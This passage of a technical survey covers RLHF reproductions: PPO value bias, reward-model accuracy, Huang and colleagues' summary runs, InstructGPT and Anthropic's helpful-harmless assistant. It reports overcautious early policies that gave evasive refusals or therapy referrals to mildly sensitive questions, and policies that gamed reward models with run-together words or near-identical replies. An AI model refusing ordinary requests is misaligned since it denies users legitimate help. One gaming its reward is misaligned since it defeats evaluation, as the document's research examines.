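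A value network copied from the reward model starts with the reward model's untrained scores. It should predict the final reward at every token, but in the example above the reward model gave −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at EOS. If −4.87 were used as the prediction, the first token would appear to have improved the outcome by about 5.5 points, however good or bad it was. Whitening the advantages removes their average but not the difference between early and late tokens. The error shrinks only as the value network learns.

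*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this bias as a cause of shrinking responses when PPO trains models to write long chains of reasoning. It proposes holding the policy fixed and training the value network on the policy's responses until the network's predictions are accurate, before starting PPO. Responses of 53 tokens leave less room for the bias to build up, and most of the Reddit runs succeeded without this step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) instead proposes training the reward model so that it can also serve as the value network.

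### How accurate the reward models were

The table gives Huang and colleagues' averages over four seeds. A "label batch" is one of the numbered groups in which OpenAI collected its comparisons.

| Validation accuracy | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Label batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Label batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Label batch 17 | 75.2% | 75.7% | 73.4% |
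| News articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |

Overall accuracy rises with model size, but it depends heavily on which comparisons the test contains. The 1B model does no better than chance on batch 11 but gets more than three quarters of batch 13 right. It beats both larger models on batch 13, so a test on that batch alone would have reversed the conclusion about size. The results on news are encouraging because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts.

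One reason for the variation is that the validation set contains many kinds of summary that the training set lacks. Each comparison pairs summaries from two sources, such as a supervised model and a human writer. The training set has 47 different pairings of sources and the Reddit validation set has 241. Validation accuracy therefore measures how well a reward model scores unfamiliar summaries, as it must when PPO changes the policy.

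Huang and colleagues were also puzzled that the 6.9B model was 79.5% accurate on comparisons that labellers had marked 1 on their nine-point scale, but 76.5% accurate on those marked 9. They read 1 as very low confidence. But the scale recorded both which summary was better and how sure the labeller was, so 1 and 9 probably mean strong preferences for opposite summaries. This would explain why accuracy is lowest in the middle, at 58.9% for comparisons marked 4 and 58.1% for those marked 6, and why the table has no row for 5, the point of indifference.

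A reward model should also be calibrated, meaning that the gap between two scores should predict how often labellers prefer the higher-scoring summary. Accuracy was higher when the gap was larger, but it did not follow the Bradley–Terry formula closely. Huang and colleagues think the unfamiliar pairings in the validation set are probably responsible. Models trained with direct preference optimisation on the same comparisons, in the same order, were less accurate than the reward models at all three sizes.

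The researchers also compared the reward models' choices with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 2.8B and 6.9B models matched its choices on 72.6% and 76.7% of comparisons, but the 1B model matched them on only about 40%, which is below chance. The researchers concluded that the 1B model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a later test, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, in which a policy trained against a 1B reward model from the same project did much better than the supervised model.

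### Win rates and length

Huang and colleagues tested the finished policies by having GPT-3.5 compare the policies' summaries with the human-written references. They asked it which summary better covered the most important points without unimportant details, and randomised the order of the two. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summary on nearly 80% of posts. In 2020, human judges preferred a 6.7B policy's summaries to the references 70% of the time, but because the judges differed, the figures can't show which policy was better.

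Hugging Face's later tests give an idea of how much the choice of judge affects the results. Hugging Face reused the 1B supervised and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released, and compared summaries with the references in each test.

| Judge | 1B supervised model | 1B policy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 52.8% (PPO) | Hugging Face, 2024 documentation |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% (PPO) | Hugging Face, current documentation |
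| GPT-4 | 21.3% | 40.1% (RLOO) | Hugging Face, 2024 post |

RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that needs no value network. The policies in the third column may differ, but the supervised model is the same, and its win rate falls from 34.4% to 21.3% when GPT-4 replaces GPT-3.5 as the judge. So a win rate of 40% under one judge can be a larger improvement than 50% under another. In all three tests, the policy clearly beats the supervised model.

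Human judges reached the same conclusion in an earlier open replication. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, trained models of up to 20 billion parameters on the same Reddit data, and their 6B and 20B policies won more than 70% of comparisons with supervised models of the same size. They used different settings from Huang and colleagues, with β a tenth as large (0.005) and only eight layers of each policy trained. In other tests, freezing layers by itself reduced the drift from the starting model.

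Length again accounts for some of the advantage. PPO summaries were generally longer than those of the supervised models, and their win rate rose with length. When Huang and colleagues grouped the 6.9B models' summaries by their length relative to the reference, the PPO policy beat the supervised model in every group, so extra length alone can't explain the improvement. The results don't show whether longer summaries are better or GPT-3.5 just prefers them.

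One of the paper's sample summaries contains an error that length and average win rate would not reveal. In the original post, the writer's mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer takes revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" with the bass so high that the walls vibrate. The 1B policy's summary attributes the vibrating walls to the mother and leaves out the revenge. The reference summary is accurate, but a 6.9B reward model gave the two summaries almost identical scores, 1.33 and 1.34.

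Most tokens in the trained models' summaries were also the ones the pretrained model ranked most likely at that point. The tokens that differed were mostly at the beginning of the summary and at the end, where the trained models stopped. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the ability to summarise came from pretraining.

### Whitening the rewards

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening, the rescaling step from the 2019 code. Whitening gave shorter summaries and a lower win rate. At the same length, summaries from both kinds of policy did about equally well, so the shorter length seems to explain the lower win rate.

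The paper doesn't explain why whitening shortens the summaries, but the formula suggests a reason. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, whitening and then restoring the mean turns a token's reward r into

(r − μ)/σ + μ = r/σ + μ × (1 − 1/σ).

The second term is the same for every token. If μ is positive and σ is below 1, the term is negative, so every extra token lowers the total reward. For example, if a 30-token summary gets a score of 3 at the end and nothing elsewhere, then, ignoring the KL penalty and the padding, μ is 0.1, σ is 0.54, and the term is −0.086 per token. Ten more tokens would lower the total whitened reward by 0.86, equal to about 0.46 points of the original score. This would favour short summaries even if the reward model did not.

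Havrilla and colleagues found that rescaling rewards significantly improved performance, but they divided by a running estimate of the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. This gives r/σ with no constant term, so the two findings are compatible.

The 2024 paper also describes the shift_mean option incorrectly in one place. According to the text, setting it to true restores the mean, but the code printed beneath, which is correct, restores the mean when the option is false.

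### The 1B runs that failed

Two of the four 1B policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, compared with 18 nats for the final 1.3B policy in 2020. They reached a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, that penalty was about 2.5 points for one and 4.25 for the other, so the reward model must have scored their summaries very highly. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries on less than 20% of posts. The supervised model achieved 34.4% in Hugging Face's test with the same judge, so PPO had made the model worse.

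The summaries ran words together without spaces. One began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The optimiser was working correctly, because the policy had found text with a higher reward. The KL penalty discouraged drift from the reference model but was too weak to prevent it.

With a single seed, the researchers could have reported either that the method works at 1B or that it doesn't, depending on whether that run was healthy or failed. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, but they show that neither report would have been reliable. Averaging the four win rates would also have been misleading, because the average would have described a mediocre model that none of the runs produced.

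Ranking the policies by total reward alone would have put the failed ones first. Hugging Face describes total reward in its documentation as the ultimate objective, which should keep rising if training works as intended. Reward must rise for training to succeed, but it also rose in the failed runs. Checking their KL divergence or reading a few summaries would have warned of the failure.

The reward models' validation accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across the four 1B seeds, although the resulting policies were very different, so it would not have helped predict those differences. Because the researchers trained all three stages with each seed, their results can't separate a flaw in a particular reward model from bad luck during PPO. Training several PPO policies against the same reward model would help tell them apart.

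Spangher and colleagues saw a related failure in their much larger comparison. Some policies earned high rewards by giving nearly identical responses to different prompts, which the researchers noticed only when they compared the reward curves with win rates. They therefore advised looking at both, although the win rates were also uncertain because the judge was only about 70% accurate.

### What became of the code

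The procedure entered TRL in 2024 as a new trainer called PPOv2. According to TRL's release notes, reposted as *Major and breaking changes*, the developers later removed the old PPO trainer and gave its name to the new one. PPOTrainer can therefore refer to entirely different implementations in different versions of TRL, and a study that gives only the trainer's name does not specify which one it used.

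TRL's current defaults still match most of the 2024 settings, including the learning rate, β, λ, both clipping ranges and the 53-token response length, which suits few tasks other than Reddit summaries. One exception is Adam's ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁸, whereas Huang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵. A smaller ε allows larger early updates to parameters with small gradients, as the rewrite of the 2019 code showed. Repeating the 2024 runs therefore requires setting ε and the missing-EOS penalty by hand.

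Hugging Face has checked the PPO trainer on this task only with the 1B model. It planned a 6.9B run in 2024 but couldn't finish it because the hardware was taken for other jobs. It did complete a 6.9B run with RLOO, and GPT-4 preferred that model's summaries to the reference summaries 78.7% of the time. The post announcing that result includes an example calculation that adds log(π/ρ) to the reward instead of subtracting it, the same sign error as in Hugging Face's 2023 post on the 2019 code.

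Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) divides the library into a stable part, which follows fixed compatibility rules, and an experimental part, which can change at any time. The stable part includes supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, direct preference optimisation, and two methods without a value network, RLOO and GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview marks the PPO trainer as experimental, so researchers who use that trainer to reproduce the 2024 results need to record the exact library version and their settings.

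## InstructGPT: rankings across many tasks (2022)

The summary experiments trained each policy on a single task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the varied requests customers sent to OpenAI's API, through which developers use its models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and named the resulting policies InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's responses to those of the original 175B GPT-3.

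### Prompts and labellers

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. They were using an earlier version of InstructGPT, fine-tuned only on example responses, and a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts per customer and removed duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening. They also split the data by customer, so that no customer appeared in both training and test data. In the reward model's data, 46% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12% were general questions, 11% asked for brainstorming and only 4% asked for a summary. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

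Before that earlier version existed, customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves.

| Dataset | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Labellers' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11,295 | 1,430 | an example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | none |

The supervised data contains fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the researchers often built several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

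OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the policies faced a somewhat different standard from the one they had learned. (Anthropic studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness directly in the same year.)

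### From one ranking to many comparisons

As in 2019, labellers saw more than two responses to each prompt, but they now ranked all of them instead of only picking the best. They first rated each response from 1 to 7, and could rank responses as tied. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The 33,207 training rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties, compared with 64,709 for the final reward models of 2020.

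The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so one ranking contains at most 4.6 bits of information, while separate choices on the six pairs could contain 6. For nine responses, the limits are 18.5 and 36 bits.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Each response belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the model trained on it in up to three separate updates when K = 4 and up to eight when K = 9. Shuffling had much the same effect as extra passes, and a second pass also made reward models overfit.

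The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element and average their losses:

loss for one ranking = −[sum over its pairs of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))] / [K(K − 1)/2].

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1. The model has the top two in the wrong order.

| Pair (preferred first) | Score gap | Loss |
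|---|---|---|
| A, B | −1 | 1.313 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.313 |
| A, D | 2 | 0.127 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.127 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.049 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.313 |
| Average | | 0.374 |

The mistake on A and B accounts for more than half of the total. The gradients sum to an upward push of 0.187 on A's score and downward pushes of 0.094, 0.020 and 0.073 on the scores of B, C and D. The model receives all of these in one update, then moves on to other prompts. If the pairs were shuffled, A's text would appear in three updates, giving the model three chances to memorise it.

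Grouping also saves computation because the reward model processes each response only once. A ranking of four responses takes 4 passes instead of the 12 needed for six separate pairs, and a ranking of nine takes 9 instead of 72. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

The printed formula applies this division to an average over all pairs in the dataset, which taken literally would divide twice. The sum above fits the written description. Ouyang and colleagues also dropped tied pairs but didn't say whether they reduced the divisor to match.

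The reward model trained for one pass over the data, in batches of 64 prompts with up to 2,304 pairs per batch, so it received about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ by up to 50% made little difference.

### A 6B reward model for every policy

The same 6B reward model scored the responses of all three policies, including the 175B one. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This instability was also a problem for the value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained reliably across a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies.

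A small reward model also greatly reduces the computing resources PPO needs. With a 175B policy, a 175B reference model and two 6B networks, the program holds 362 billion parameters, rather than the 700 billion it would hold if all four were 175B. Using the same reward model for every policy also makes the effect of policy size easier to see.

Ouyang and colleagues write in the main text that the reward model started from the supervised model, but in the appendix that the final version started from a 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". They got similar results from all the starting points they tried, so the discrepancy probably matters little. Before PPO, they shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' example responses averaged 0.

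The project also used two kinds of supervised model, which are easy to confuse. The baseline in the results was trained for 16 passes over the example responses. Its validation loss began to worsen after one pass, but the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. The policies started from a different model, which was trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This model was also the reference for the KL penalty.

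| PPO setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 256,000 (about 8 per prompt) |
| Batch size | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 1, in 8 mini-batches of 64 |
| β | 0.02 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Longest prompt and response | about 1,000 tokens each |
| Value network learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶ (5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 175B policy) |
| Policy weights | moving average with decay 0.992 |

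### Lost skills and the pretraining mix

PPO made the policies worse at several standard tests, an effect the researchers call an "alignment tax". The table gives results for the 175B models. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and the DROP questions often require counting or comparing numbers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a text. In the few-shot versions, the prompt includes worked examples.

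| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

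The remedy in the last column adds ordinary pretraining to PPO. The policy maximises

expected [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y) / ρ(y))] + γ × expected [log π(d)].

The first average is over the policy's responses y to customer prompts x, and the second is over texts d from GPT-3's pretraining data. Raising log π(d) makes the policy better at predicting those texts, as in pretraining. For each mini-batch, the program computes the PPO and pretraining gradients, multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8 and adds the two. The name InstructGPT usually refers to policies trained with this mix.

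The program used eight pretraining examples per PPO episode, which doubled the training time. With four, the model's pretraining loss often rose during the run. Using 32 gave better human ratings in early trials but made training several times slower.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better than the simpler option of raising the KL penalty, which already discourages drift. The researchers set γ to 0 in the 1.3B policy and raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining mix, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with only a small drop in reward. The KL penalty probably worked less well because it compares the models only on responses to customer prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the policy's predictions change for other kinds of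 text.

The penalty was still needed with the mix. Human ratings were best with β between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. On DROP without examples, the policy trained with the mix still scored 12 points below GPT-3, about the same as the supervised baseline, which suggests that PPO was not the only cause of the loss. The mix also helped less with longer training. When the researchers doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3B policy, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

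(The appendix table with these results also lists identical ROUGE scores for news and Reddit summaries across all 12 models. At least one of the two rows must be a copying error.)

### Preferences, truthfulness and toxicity

The next table shows how often labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT policy's response to that of another 175B model.

| Opponent | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
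| GPT-3 with a prefix that encourages it to follow instructions | 71 ± 4% |
| Supervised baseline | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Their tasks tend to be easy to score, such as classification, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest reward model score, and the winning prefix is in the second row.

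The result for the 1.3B policy comes from an indirect comparison. Labellers compared every model with the 175B supervised baseline, and the 1.3B policy beat it more often than the 175B GPT-3 did. The prompts could have favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for its predecessor, but results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also made things up less often. When a task called for using only the information supplied, as in a summary, labellers found invented information in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% of GPT-3's, averaged over model sizes. Evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. In the longer version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more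 often". Two colleagues had pointed out to them that the automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human ratings showed a small but significant improvement, except that the 1.3B policy with the pretraining mix did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the difference disappeared without that request. When asked for biased and offensive language, the 175B policy followed the instruction more closely than GPT-3 did, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

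Some faults probably came from the comparisons. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B policy replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and then listed them. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general because they had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

### Whose preferences

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To test whether the policies had only learned these labellers' preferences, the researchers hired a second group that contributed no training data and took no screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

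The researchers tested the reward model in a similar way. They divided the training labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five with three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for those in the group left out. (The appendix swaps these two numbers.) The loss of about three points is small, so most of what the reward model learned was common to these labellers. But they all came from the same two suppliers, so the experiment doesn't test how well the model predicts the preferences of people outside that pool.

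The pool of labellers was narrow. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Most comparisons were each judged by only one labeller, which hides disagreements. Labellers also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues note that the policies also reflect their own preferences, because they wrote the labeling instructions and settled unclear cases. Customers chose the prompts, possibly with aims that their own users would not share. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

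OpenAI's researchers aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group of people for a specific application. They do not claim that this group is the right one, and they think one system cannot satisfy everyone's preferences. They suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to a minority's judgements when a text particularly affects that minority. The pairwise loss does neither, because it treats disagreement between groups as noise.

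### What a reproducer lacks

Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" on the conference's checklist when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. The customer prompts, example responses, rankings and initial GPT-3 weights are all private. OpenAI's public repository for the project contains a model card, samples from the models on public tests and a link to the labelling instructions.

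The appendices specify most of the training settings, but not the value of λ, which PPO uses to compute advantages. For the policy's learning rate, the text gives the range searched but not the final values. The second omission matters because, without the pretraining mix, every 1.3B and 6B run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

Training the 175B policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Reproducing this step would therefore take relatively little compute, but it would still require a pretrained model of that size.

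The models that OpenAI sold under the InstructGPT name differed from the ones in the paper. In a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described them as updated versions that used the same human feedback but a "slightly different" training method. It later disclosed that it had trained several of them, including text-davinci-001, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Researchers who tested those models through the API to study the effects of PPO were therefore studying supervised fine-tuning instead.

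## Anthropic's assistant: helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (2022)

InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first during training and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Anthropic, the company that later released the Claude models, collected separate comparisons for each goal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used both sets to train chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. A reward model trained on only one set was worse than chance at predicting people's preferences in the other. Many early policies trained on both sets gave the same evasive advice whenever a question was even slightly sensitive.

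### Choosing the better or the worse reply

A labeller typed a message to the assistant and saw two replies, from either the same model or two different ones. For the helpfulness data, labellers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the assistant to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. In training, the other reply counted as preferred. The conversation continued from the reply the labeller picked and typically produced about four comparisons.

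| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers made the starting model by context distillation instead of supervised training, so labellers did not have to write example responses. They put sample conversations with a good assistant in front of other text and recorded a pretrained model's predictions. They then trained the model to make the same predictions without the conversations.

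Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest from Upwork. The researchers chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, not by checking their choices. On about 320 comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the 2020 summary project. After correcting for chance, these figures are 26% and 54%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as treating labellers' choices as evidence about what is helpful, not as an extension of the designers' judgement.

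Bai and colleagues tried having labellers review one another's choices. Labellers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so screening on agreement would have penalised some of the most useful conversations. But light supervision had a drawback, as labellers often preferred replies containing links that did not work, even though the instructions warned about invented websites.

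### Pretraining the reward model on public rankings

Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining between its reward models' language pretraining and their training on human comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this stage, in which the reward model trains on millions of pairs built from public Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that undo suspected vandalism.

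The researchers converted each ranking into two simpler comparisons. If text A ranked above text B, the reward model learned to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B". This taught it to judge whether a label fitted a text rather than to place all the texts in one order. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from a new task, models pretrained this way were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on rankings has to unlearn the old order when the new task ranks texts differently.

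They tested the whole stage on the 2020 summary comparisons, HellaSwag and five datasets of ethical judgements. With 500 pairs, the stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models gained less. The stage therefore saves the most labelling when comparisons are scarce, and probably mattered less for the 2022 assistant, which had tens of thousands of them.

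The reward model then trained for one pass over the human comparisons, at a hundredth of the learning rate used in language pretraining.

### Accuracy and calibration

For reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, a 13-million-parameter model trained on 80,000 comparisons should reach 66%, and a 52-billion-parameter model 72%. Doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point, close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries. Doubling the model adds only 0.5 points, compared with their 1.8. Accuracy followed a less regular trend when the training data mixed both goals.

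The reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, as labellers preferred the higher-scoring reply somewhat more often than the models predicted. Accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, as a policy's replies do after training.

The researchers also tested the reward models on comparisons written in advance to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The best model chose correctly 86% of the time, while people in a separate study averaged 75%. Its few confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The model scored a long reply that wrongly puts the total number of electors at 270 much higher than one that admits to not knowing and suggests a search.

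### How the assistant learned to refuse

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Models trained on only one kind of data had far below 50% accuracy on the other. This makes sense because useful instructions for a robbery make a reply more helpful but also more harmful.

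Reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both, and an uneven mix reduced accuracy less in larger models. The researchers suggest that this was because larger models were better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. They also kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness loss by up to 10. A weight of 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on the two goals was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with equal weights.

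A reward model that handles both goals can still train an overcautious policy. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues separated the scores on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and found that the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper extreme of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. A policy can score well on harmful requests by learning to recognise them and reply "I can't answer that", which is much easier than learning to be useful.

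The way labellers chose replies made this worse. Harmful conversations always continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn they rarely included a skilful response to a dangerous request. The researchers had hoped the assistant would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to change the user's mind, but it mostly learned from their data what to avoid.

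Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO partly solved the problem. The researchers also recommended that labellers pick the better reply even when trying to provoke harm. But early trials of a similar rule confused labellers, who had to aim for bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at once. Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remained in the finished assistants. Labellers found policies trained only for helpfulness more helpful, but these policies were much easier to provoke into behaving badly.

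Training for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not reduce the largest models' general abilities, although PPO had reduced InstructGPT's. On tests given without worked examples, the 13B and 52B policies did better than their starting models on everything except TriviaQA. Small models got worse. The two projects mostly used different tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

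### Weekly retraining

The reward models were least reliable on high-scoring replies, for which there were few comparisons. Bai and colleagues therefore put their best policies into the chat interface, collected comparisons of the new replies, added them to the old data and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They called this "iterated online" training, but each reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained against it, unlike in the online runs of 2019. Because PPO makes a policy's replies less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

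The final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell as the replies improved, from 74% for the starting model's replies to 70% for best-of-n replies and 67% for replies from the weekly policies. Labellers clearly preferred the weekly policies to earlier ones, but the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better PPO settings.

A controlled test removed these two advantages. The researchers trained two 52B policies with the same settings, one using 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and the other using about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This shows that comparisons of better replies help training more than the same number of comparisons of the starting model's replies. The test does not isolate the benefit of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling.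 The labellers also probably improved as the project went on. During the weekly stage, some of those hired through Upwork could also edit a reply, which produced a comparison between the edited and original versions, though these made up less than 10% of that stage's data.

Labellers' preference for the later policies grew much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from a difference in the conversations. In training, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in labellers' tests the competing policies generated all the replies. To compare the two measures, the researchers converted scores to Elo points, with one unit of reward equal to 174 points. (Read in the natural way, their formula for converting Elo differences to win rates lacks a minus sign. It would give a model rated 174 points higher a win rate of 27%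 instead of 73%.)

### One reward model to optimise, another to check

Measuring overoptimisation directly requires labellers to judge many versions of a policy. Bai and colleagues devised a test that needs less labelling. They split the comparisons from the first two sources randomly in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the training reward model, and used the other, the test reward model, only to score the results. If a policy exploits an error that only the training reward model has, its score from that model rises but its score from the test reward model does not.

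| PPO setting | Main runs | Split-half test | Weekly policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Longest reply, in tokens | 128 | 32 | 128 |

The KL penalty was too small to constrain the policy. At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 nats from the initial policy lowers the reward by 0.1, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

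The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave the policy higher average scores than the test reward model did. Because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of held-out replies before comparing the scores.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against a 52B reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when a 52B model scored them, which showed that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

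A gap between the two reward models' scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but the test can miss serious problems. Both models learned from the same pool of labellers and started from the same kind of pretrained model, so they could share a weakness, such as a preference for confident falsehoods. A policy that exploited this weakness would raise both scores together.

### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

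In all these runs, the reward for much of training rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward thus took about four times the divergence.

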